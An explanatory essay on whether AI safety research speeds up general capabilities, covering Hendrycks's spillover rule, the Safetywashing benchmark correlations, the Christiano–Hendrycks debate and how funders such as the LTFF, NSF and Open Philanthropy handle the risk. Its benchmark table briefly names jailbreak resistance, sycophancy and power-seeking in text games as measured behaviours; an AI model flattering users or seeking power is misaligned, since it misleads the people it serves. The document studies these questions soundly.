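# Capabilities Externalities as a Reason Not to Fund Alignment Research

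## What a capabilities externality is

A capabilities externality occurs when safety research speeds up general AI capabilities as a side effect. The usual example is InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI made the default for software developers in January 2022. They were versions of GPT-3 trained further on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents the change as the first time the company's alignment research went into its product, and reports fewer invented facts and slightly less toxic text. The new models were also more useful to customers. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

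Economists use "externality" for an effect on people outside a transaction, such as pollution. Safety research has a capabilities externality, also called spillover, when it helps make AI more powerful sooner, which affects everyone who has to live with that AI. Some researchers and funders conclude that such research should get little or no money. Others reply that the side effect is small and that losing the research would do more harm.

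Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper written for governments and foundations, also counts work that might stop developers from building or releasing a misaligned system, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following instructions. Much of the difficulty in separating alignment from capabilities comes from instruction-following, because a model that follows instructions better is both more aligned and more capable. OpenAI described training GPT-3 to follow instructions as a way to "unlock" abilities the model already had, using less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Whether that counts as a new capability is partly a question of definition, but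 customers could now easily get things out of the model that had been hard to get before.

Three methods come up often in the dispute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal activity to work out which computations produce its behaviour. Scaffolding is software around a model (loops, tools, memory, helper models) that lets it act over many steps.

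Safety methods can also lower capabilities. OpenAI found that training on customers' tasks alone made its models worse at some academic language tests. It called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing in some of the original training data. OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to adopt techniques that made models worse. If that is right, the safety methods that reach products are mostly those that reduce capabilities only slightly or improve them, and a list of famous safety methods will exaggerate how often safety work improves capabilities.

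### Five routes from safety work to capabilities

InstructGPT is an example of the most direct route, in which developers apply a safety technique and the model gets better. Guest and colleagues point out that researchers have used RLHF both to improve summaries and to make models decline harmful requests. They also mention debate, a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The proposal presented debate as a safety method and described how it could improve accuracy at classifying images. Safety techniques now have more opportunities to improve capabilities in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent capability gains to new techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which is when they also apply RLHF. Safety and capabilities work now often happen at the same stage, though the new techniques did not necessarily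 come from safety research.

A finding from safety research can also help people who never use the safety method. In 2023 a team working on models that handle longer texts wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. Guest and colleagues cite this case but doubt that such insights matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to build more capable systems that an idea from safety researchers may add little.

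Alignment research can also produce tools that shorten AI development. Scalable oversight methods, for example, help people judge AI outputs that are too difficult for them to judge unaided. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) cites these methods as an example of overlap between alignment and capabilities research. AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless, and the same techniques will probably help developers produce good training data. Automating research would shorten development the most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may themselves hold capabilities back, because developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems for research. On that view, each success in alignment allows capabilities to advance faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation may accelerate safety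 less than capabilities, because safety is harder to measure.

Safety work can also advance capabilities more slowly, by increasing a developer's revenue. A safer model sells better, and the revenue pays for the next training run. Lower risk lets a developer release a system in more settings, and advances in interpretability could help companies meet laws that require explainable decisions. A release can also prompt rivals to respond. Guest and colleagues cite a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that certain safety advances give a company very little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

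The fifth route is through attention and people. A warning that AI could be very dangerous usually implies that it could be very powerful, and some people respond by building it. Concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Safety and capabilities research also need similar computing resources and expertise, so someone trained on a safety grant can use those skills on a product team, and an applicant can describe capabilities work as safety work. Guest and colleagues think that drawing attention to AI now has little effect because it already gets so much. They think money is more likely to be diverted when a large programme has a broad scope or vague definitions.

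### Three forms of restraint

Restraint means holding back because of spillover. A funder can decline to pay for the work, and a researcher can decline to do it or to publish the results.

Refusing a grant stops a project only if nobody else funds it, and companies are often willing to pay for work that improves their products. Dropping a project prevents the spillover but also gives up the safety benefit. Keeping a result secret lets those who hold it use it, but outsiders can't criticize it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, chose secrecy for its research on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. According to Ngo, it did so because it thought the work could advance capabilities. A milder version is to share a finding only with people who are building safeguards. Guest and colleagues propose this for some results but concede that it goes against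 scientific norms of openness and will often be the wrong choice. Secrecy also doesn't block the commercial route, since a company can hide a method and still sell the model it improved.

The word has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses "capability restraint" to mean restraint in developing powerful AI itself, which is much broader than what a safety funder controls by refusing a grant.

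### What a refusal has to establish

Refusing to fund alignment research because of capabilities spillover is justified only if the research would make capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would, and the harm from this speed-up would exceed the research's safety benefit.

The first claim is about counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives because of a piece of work. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in March that a company would have found by September. The team has brought that capability forward by at most six months, however impressive the method is. An improvement in a model's scores after a safety technique is applied shows that the technique helps, but not how much later others would have found it.

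The second claim depends on speed being harmful and on an expected-value calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses. One reason to think speed is harmful is that faster progress leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, an argument that *Against racing to AGI* develops for rivalries between AI developers.

The two claims are in tension. Guest and colleagues observe that companies already have strong reasons to do alignment work that makes their systems more useful, so public or charitable money might replace theirs. If so, a grant for such work causes little acceleration but also adds little safety, because the work would have been done anyway. A funder may well turn it down because the money would do more elsewhere, but spillover would be a minor reason at most. The case for refusing a grant because of spillover is strongest when nobody else was about to do the work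 and it would still help capabilities a good deal.

### From dangerous technologies to dangerous research projects

The underlying idea predates the present dispute. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that bans on technologies with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it early would help with other threats, such as nanotechnology.

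Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put more weight on when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He wrote that turning "funding spigots" on or off can affect all of these. The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes the passage.

By 2022 writers on AI safety were applying the idea to research projects within a single technology. They asked whether a project made differential progress, meaning that it improved safety more than capabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika turned this into a rule that safety researchers should avoid spillover into capabilities, and "capabilities externalities" entered the field's vocabulary. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI considered the argument that two units of alignment progress justify one unit of capabilities progress. He worried that part of alignment work must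 be done in sequence, and that little time will remain for that part once early forms of human-level AI exist.

The standard's strictness depends on its wording. Guest and colleagues ask for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. Suppose the world makes 1 unit of safety progress and 10 units of capabilities progress. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and 2 of capabilities raises the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.17. It would meet a standard that requires only a better ratio, but not one that requires more safety progress than capabilities progress. Because industry spends so much on capabilities, even safety work that contributes a fair amount to capabilities can improve the overall ratio.

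Sorting technologies was already difficult, and the narrowing to projects made it harder. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would put superintelligence where Bostrom put it in 2002, and wonders whether the category just reflects whatever people fear at the time. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may make its owner more willing to strike first. An attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen, who has argued that some alignment work plausibly sped up AI, considers these ambiguities a serious problem because funders increasingly use the category to make decisions. A safety technique and the capability it adds can sit in the same set of model weights, whereas vaccines and pathogens are at least separate things.

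### Can anyone sort research by its effects?

Ngo thinks the attempt is mistaken because "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems fairly well but research badly. Important discoveries tend to connect fields in ways that nobody foresees. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles covering all life. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because those who think alignment is harder regard more of the existing work as useless or harmful. Ngo adds that most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks and belongs in neither category.

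The first two objections each challenge a claim that a funder needs to justify a refusal. If nobody can foresee where a discovery will lead, the funder will struggle to show that a project would speed up capabilities progress, and if experts disagree about which effects are good, it will also struggle to show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The funder could still justify refusing, since funders in every field bet on uncertain effects, and Ngo's own list of overlaps, from RLHF to interpretability, suggests that some spillovers are visible early. But the objections do rule out a clean list of safe and unsafe topics.

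Ngo instead sorts research by its character, using two criteria. The first is whether the work targets average performance or the worst case, meaning rare and serious misbehaviour. The second is whether it tries to make systems work, to study their behaviour, or to understand the thinking behind that behaviour. Building ever larger models is in one corner of the resulting grid, and agent foundations is in the opposite corner, which Ngo calls alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that for a safety claim, the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than its 99.9% score. The grid is less useful for the grants people argue about, because Ngo puts RLHF, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability all in the middle column, between average case and worst case.

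A commenter on the post offered a simpler definition: alignment research is research whose main goal is to find out how to make AIs aligned. The commenter argued that people usually state their goals, and that researchers can judge their own motives more easily than the long-run impact of their work. Ngo replied that this definition would exclude someone who only wants to know how neural networks work, but include a team that trains a frontier model in order to study its alignment. Someone could read everything by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and still not know whether it counted as alignment research. Ngo also feared that grants would go to whoever said they held the right beliefs. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, has similarly complained that people who argue over the two labels are often really asking whether somebody is a good person for doing the research.

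The commenter largely agreed with Ngo about grants. In the commenter's view, the definition was advice to researchers about what to work on, and grantmakers should consider whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, regardless of the applicant's intentions. Funders would therefore still have to estimate a proposal's effects.

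## A rule against spillover and how it is measured

Funders could estimate a proposal's effects more easily if researchers measured them. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, co-wrote two pieces asking researchers to do so. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) was written for machine-learning researchers in general, and *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, was written for people already worried about AI catastrophe. Under the rule in both, anyone who claims to have made AI safer should show that the work improved safety more than it improved general capabilities, and preferably that it did not improve general capabilities at all.

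The reasoning starts from the idea that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer blunders, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. A technique that raises both a safety score and general capabilities therefore has an unclear effect on overall safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected humanity to need capabilities eventually and did not call them bad. Part of their argument was that a great many people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that job to them and use the results later. The series also warns that if thousands of people join the safety field and each improves capabilities a little on the side, the field could hasten the danger it was meant to reduce.

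### The trendline test

The worked example comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a model's accuracy on it is the share it labels correctly. Anomaly detection is a safety task in which a model must detect inputs unlike its training data, so that it can pass them to a person or respond cautiously. The model gives each image an anomaly score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

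Researchers grade these scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of ordinary images falsely flagged at each threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image models by accuracy and anomaly-detection AUROC, and the two rose together along a line. Training a better classifier is therefore one way to get a better anomaly detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts an AUROC of 75% for one model and 80% for a more accurate one. A technique that turns the first model into the second raises AUROC by five points, but any other way of reaching the same accuracy would probably have done the same. If a different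 technique raises the first model's AUROC to 80% without changing its accuracy, the whole gain is above the line and counts as differential progress.

In the series, Hendrycks and his co-author extended the line to 100% accuracy and got an AUROC of only about 88%. A perfect classifier would still rank about one in eight pairs of anomalous and ordinary images in the wrong order. If the line holds that far, which nobody can check on existing models, better classifiers alone will never solve anomaly detection, and researchers will also need methods that raise AUROC at a given level of accuracy.

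Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this into two steps. The researcher measures how much a new method improves the safety metric, then measures its effect on something that tracks general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. "More precautious" researchers can instead require that it leave capabilities roughly unchanged. Most critics object only to this stricter standard.

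### Which research passes

The series splits the goal of truthfulness into three parts. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world, calibration means holding them with the right confidence, and honesty means reporting them as the model internally represents them, so an honest model can still be wrong. Accuracy is a general capability, and a model that sought truth as hard as possible would be a research tool that people would use to build better AI. Hendrycks and his co-author therefore told safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. Hendrycks noted that even work on honesty could improve capabilities, because a lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but does not show, and developers might use it to get more out of the model.

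Preference learning, which includes RLHF, fails the test because people prefer smarter models, for instance when they compare two summaries. Companies had collected similar judgements for years to improve translation, advertising and search. The series instead recommended machine ethics, which is work on models that understand and follow ethical considerations such as wellbeing, promises and impartiality. These considerations contain much less information about how to do general tasks than comparisons of summaries do. But machine ethics would also fail the test if a researcher built a better general predictor of consequences in order to model an ethics of consequences, because that would advance capabilities.

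Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, passed the test on stronger evidence. In vision, almost no robustness method improved accuracy on ordinary images, and training on adversarial images reduced it sharply. That loss is an alignment tax, and the series does not recommend lowering capabilities for its own sake. Hendrycks made an exception for text, where adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve general capabilities.

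Hendrycks and his co-author also limited the rule. They granted that safety work could hasten danger through the commercial route, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They wrote that extreme sensitivity to side effects "proves too much" because it would also count against any public discussion of catastrophic risk. They also saw more reason to accept some advance in capabilities if safety research ever became impossible without it.

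Hendrycks and Mazeika did not think that point had come. They answered the objection that researchers need more capable models before they can study long-term problems by arguing that many neglected problems could already be studied. They also rejected the argument that a laboratory should race ahead because its motives are the purest. They thought such a lead would be hard to keep, and that the same resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research.

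### From methods to benchmarks

Two years later, Hendrycks supplied the idea for a much larger measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the benchmarks that safety researchers use measure anything different from general capabilities. The title means presenting capabilities improvements as safety progress.

They first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They took 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense, and rescaled each so that the models' results had mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is

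w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Among 26 chat models this one dimension captured 70.8% of the variation in results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while the far larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

For each safety benchmark they then calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −100% means that the order is reversed. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

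Their results for some of the best-known benchmarks, with every score arranged so that higher means safer, were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in scalable oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Sentences written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
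| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also used for scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to human-written prompts that try to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
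| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with capabilities. Training computation showed nearly the same pattern. Across models for which it was known or estimated, it had an 83.1% correlation with TruthfulQA scores. The negative correlations at the bottom of the table mean that more capable models did worse, flattering users more and knowing more that would help someone make a weapon.

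Benchmarks in the same area often differed in how they correlated with capabilities. In machine ethics, which had been approved as a whole field in the 2022 series, scores for moral knowledge rose with capabilities but scores for moral behaviour did not. In robustness, ANLI tracked capabilities closely, as expected from Hendrycks's exception for human-written text examples, while resistance to jailbreaks did not. In a bias test called BBQ, scores on questions with too little information to answer correlated with capabilities at −37.3%, while scores on a companion set that supplied the missing information correlated at 76.8%. The test's creators included the second set as a check on question-answering, but Google DeepMind reported better results on it as a safety improvement.

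Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to whether a benchmark is separate from capabilities, and asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish their correlation with capabilities. They also recommended rechecking the figures as training methods change, which is good advice for this table because all its models date from 2024 or earlier. The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 68%, and models from the same family are not independent. The 40% threshold therefore can't separate borderline cases, though the results near 80% are well above it.

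### What the correlations leave open

The correlations show that a company can't demonstrate progress on safety merely by training a larger model and reporting a higher TruthfulQA score. But a correlation across models can't establish that people who work on a benchmark make AI more capable, as the case for refusing grants requires. More capable models may do better on a safety task even if nothing learned from that task helps anyone build a more capable model.

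Hendrycks had kept these apart in 2022. For each research area, the series covers how much general progress would help with the problem and, separately, how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. The two often differ. Better models would help with moral decision-making, for instance, but researchers could readily avoid spillover while working on it. Anomaly detection scores also rise with accuracy, as the trendline plot shows, yet Hendrycks thought spillover "especially easy to avoid" there, because most researchers take a fixed model and try to extract better anomaly scores from it.

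Calibration shows how this can happen. The Brier score, a common measure of probabilistic predictions, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, while a purer measure of calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. If c is the model's confidence in an answer and p(c) is the share of such answers that are right, the Brier score splits into two terms:

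Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

The first term is calibration error, and the second depends on how often the model is right. A model that always claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time scores 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, where lower is better. If a researcher corrects its stated confidence to 70%, which is pure calibration work, the score falls to 0.21 and every answer stays the same. If the researcher instead switches to a model that is right 90% of the time and says so, the score falls to 0.09. Differences in accuracy dominate comparisons across models, which explains the high correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers hold the model constant, but they expect that norm to erode once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving the model is an easier way to get a better score.

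Ren and colleagues' data don't fully support their verdict on scalable oversight. They say that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving capabilities, because GPQA and QuALITY scores track capabilities. But their table shows only how well models answer the questions by themselves. GPQA's questions are hard so that researchers can test whether people get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. How well a person judges with the AI's help is a separate quantity, which can't be inferred from the model's own score. Ren and colleagues argue better when they observe that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work on mathematical performance, because this is evidence about what researchers are doing, which a funder needs to know.

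A low correlation does not rule out spillover either. Better resistance to jailbreaks might let a company release a model it would otherwise have withheld, and an insight from the work might help somebody design a new one. Neither effect would appear in a ranking of existing models. The two-step test of 2022 comes closer to detecting spillover because it measures a particular method's effect on a particular model, but it would also miss both effects.

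Ren and colleagues give a reason, separate from spillover, to avoid highly correlated benchmarks. If a problem shrinks as models grow, developers will probably fix it through their normal work, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist. A funder could reasonably turn down a proposal on those grounds.

### How far the rule should reach

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing". Commenters then debated the rule under a forum post of his remarks, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The rule's critic was apparently Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, since another participant mentions "your early work on human feedback". The replies defending the rule are probably by Hendrycks, because they reuse passages from Pragmatic AI Safety.

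Christiano rejected Altman's view. He argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that getting there faster doesn't help. But he also rejected a rule against all safety work that improves capabilities, because following it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He estimated that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He based this rough guess on general considerations, such as the importance of computing power, and said that particular cases needed checking against the facts.

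Part of the disagreement was about the word "capabilities". Christiano pointed out that unreliable models and confident falsehoods keep companies from using AI in many products, so successful robustness or honesty research would make AI more valuable. Hendrycks answered that he meant general capabilities, which researchers can measure, and not commercial value. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly distinguishes what a system can do from how well people can use it to get what they want. Safety work almost inevitably improves the second, so the rule is workable only for the first. Yet the series' list of general capabilities includes "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions", which are hard to assign to just one of these categories.

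They also disagreed about the arithmetic. Hendrycks took the ratio of safety to capabilities as the ultimate standard. Christiano replied that a project yielding 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities is better than one yielding 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, although the second has the better ratio. He proposed subtracting instead:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. On that formula the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the cleaner project wins only if X is greater than 9. Hendrycks's defence of a strict rule was practical. Researchers are uncertain about their effects, they have strong incentives to improve models, and they are good at persuading themselves that a particular advance is worth it. "Avoid spillover" is harder to bend than "accept spillover when the benefits are larger".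 That is a fair argument for a strict habit among researchers. It is weaker for a funder, who can ask outsiders to assess a proposal and does not have to rely on the applicant's judgement. Another forum critic compared a demand for zero spillover to requiring renewable-energy researchers to prove that their work emits no carbon.

The two sides agreed about deliberate scaling. Christiano was much more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner to study their problems, and found the contrary arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic unpersuasive. Acceleration is larger when it is deliberate. The research can also wait, because people could learn most of the same things just as well once more capable models arrive anyway. A general ban on spillover would last indefinitely, so in many areas the easy safety gains would never be made.

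*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's wider reasoning. It quotes his view that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress", and lists as dangerous the argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same. It holds that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. Christiano put the burden of proof on the people who wanted safety researchers to worry so much about spillover, complaining that he had not seen reasonable-looking estimates from them.

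## What funders have said and done

Hendrycks addressed his rule to researchers, but funders can also apply it by turning down proposals that would advance capabilities. Few have said publicly that they do. The clearest example on record is a private donor.

### A donor and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and young organisations, mainly for AI safety. By August 2023 it was running short of money. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) appealed for donations to it and a sister fund. Someone posting as sapphire replied that they would send $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't still worried that AI safety was really "a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities".

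Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was adding two dollars to every dollar donors gave the LTFF. With matching, sapphire's donation would have been worth $0.9 million to $1.2 million, or roughly a month of grants at the pace the fund was aiming for. By mid-September, donors had given or firmly promised the fund about $1.1 million. The worry was about a deliberate front, not just spillover. sapphire also objected that several people named in the appeal had ties to Anthropic.

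Speaking personally, Linch Zhang doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% sure that work meant to improve the long-term future was beneficial on balance, and did not try to prove that a donation would do good. Zhang thought the most obvious way the Long-Term Future Fund's grants could do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The fund's managers considered this risk when assessing grants but disagreed about how much weight to give it. Zhang guessed that the fund was more careful about spillover than most large funders with similar aims, but less careful than a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding it.

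Zhang also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well, so Zhang could not name the ten worst or estimate the damage they had done. Zhang had warned colleagues about risks in particular grants, but admitted that possibly none of those warnings concerned capabilities. They were more often about interpersonal harm or professional integrity. Zhang mostly assessed projects outside alignment, so the warnings are weak evidence about the managers who handled alignment grants.

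Oliver Habryka, another manager, found sapphire's suspicion plausible. Habryka had tried to counteract spillover when assessing grants, but by then assessed only a small minority of them. Habryka doubted that AI safety was a front, and thought it more likely that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network who wanted influence had captured the field.

The most detailed defence came from a fund manager, apparently Lawrence Chan, who had recently assessed more AI safety applications than anyone else at the fund. Concern about spillover had made Chan hesitate over a job at ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities. But Chan thought that when people in the safety community had advanced capabilities, they had nearly always been trying to, and guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that does so by accident.

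Chan also argued that a shortage of grants could help capabilities. Independent safety researchers had few other sources of income, and Chan knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety. Chan thought many of the researchers the fund could not afford to support would be more likely to join a company like Anthropic. Another manager agreed, but only while money was so tight. With more money, the fund would also support promising people who were still learning, and that manager expected those grants to cause spillover more often. If Chan is right, a funder has to compare a project's spillover with the effect on capabilities of whatever the applicant would do if rejected.

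One commenter suggested that sapphire look at Orthogonal, a research group known for its caution about accidentally advancing capabilities. A donor who avoids one fund over this risk may give to another safety group instead, in which case safety research as a whole loses no money.

Nobody in the exchange gave an example of a project that the LTFF had refused because of spillover. The fund received about 1,000 applications a year and, as Parikh and Zhang acknowledged, generally gave rejected applicants no feedback. When it later described grants close to its cutoff, it disguised the projects and did not say which it had turned down, or why. Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has written that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms comes up repeatedly in that fund's debates. Funders evidently discuss the problem, but outsiders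 can't tell how often it leads them to refuse a grant.

### The National Science Foundation's scope clause

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closer to a written rule in February 2023, when it offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out projects whose safety benefit would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

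A forum announcement of the programme, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, quoted the clause as proof that research with high capabilities externalities was "explicitly out of scope". A commenter disagreed, arguing that NSF had excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. On this reading, researchers could still propose to improve a model's situational awareness, or to develop insights into how models work that would help capabilities more than safety.

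The commenter read the clause correctly. Suppose one team wants to make a medical-imaging system safer by raising its ordinary accuracy, so that it misses fewer tumours. NSF would exclude that project because the safety gain is a by-product of improving a standard metric. Suppose another team wants to build a tool that finds hidden faults inside a model, and companies could also use the tool to design much stronger models. That project is in scope however large the spillover, because the safety gain is direct. In terms of the trendline test, the clause excludes methods that only move a model along the line but allows those that lift a model above it, even if they also make the model far more capable.

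Other parts of the call also show that NSF was not sorting proposals by spillover. Applicants had to define safety precisely, list the conditions under which it would hold and test it on realistic systems. They did not have to measure effects on general capabilities, which is the second step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. NSF invited methods to improve performance by adapting a system's internal logic, though it may have meant performance on safety. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which is close to the field that had passed Hendrycks's test with the strongest evidence.

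In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million in awards to 11 projects under the programme (Cooper 2024). NSF does not publish the proposals it declines, so the awards can't show whether reviewers ever used the clause to reject a project or whether it discouraged anyone from applying.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had far more money to allocate than the LTFF. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, including eight that it especially wanted to fund and three for which it warned applicants that it would set a high bar.

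Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives reasons other than capabilities spillover for the daggers, although a decision to withhold money because of spillover would be likely to show there. The daggers mark new, more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. The foundation considered the first two areas promising in the abstract but thought their intellectual appeal had exceeded their tractability. It thought the third had failed to make clear progress. It feared that its staff might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal in any of the three, and admitted that the whole list was biased toward areas its evaluators already knew.

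None of the 21 areas has a criterion about spillover. Where the guide mentions capabilities, it usually treats them as something to preserve. For instance, the foundation wanted alternatives to training on adversarial inputs partly because this method "degrades general capabilities". It also hoped that new tests of misbehaviour would measure any loss of capability caused by the safety method. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to check whether safety methods increase capabilities.

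The section on transparent models shows why a safety funder might want to preserve capabilities. Applicants could propose either a design very close to today's leading models or a weaker one that was much easier to understand. The first kind would be more likely to produce insights that transfer to leading models and to become competitive with them. Whichever they chose, applicants eventually had to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small model with 70 million parameters. Open Philanthropy also encouraged them to analyse how much harder it would be to reach leading capabilities with the new design. Developers are more likely to adopt a competitive design, but one that matches today's models at lower cost could also speed up capabilities progress, and Open Philanthropy did not ask applicants to consider that.

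The guide comes closest to discussing side effects in its section on externalised reasoning. A language model does some of its thinking inside the network and some in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, which people can read much more easily than the network's activity. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted methods for training models that do poorly when they answer at once and much better when they reason at length in plain language. It specified that proposals should go further in this direction than companies already had reason to go.

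The foundation asked researchers to widen the gap between how well a model performs with written reasoning and without it. They can do this with or without making the model more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 30% of problems when it answers at once and 70% when it reasons in writing. One project raises the 70% to 85%. Another lowers the 30% to 10% and leaves the 70% unchanged. Both widen the gap, but only the first improves the model's best performance. A funder worried about spillover would prefer the second project, all else equal, but the foundation's criterion does not distinguish them. One of the foundation's example projects would combine small, specialised AIs into a more general system whose parts communicate in natural language.

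Elsewhere in the guide, the foundation presented a possible capability gain as an attraction. It wanted researchers to use knowledge of a model's internal workings to bring out its full abilities during safety testing, since a test that underestimates a model gives false reassurance. The foundation wrote that strong versions of this work could serve as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation", for instance by finding and removing parts of a model that only add noise. It was also inviting proposals for better capability evaluations in a separate call.

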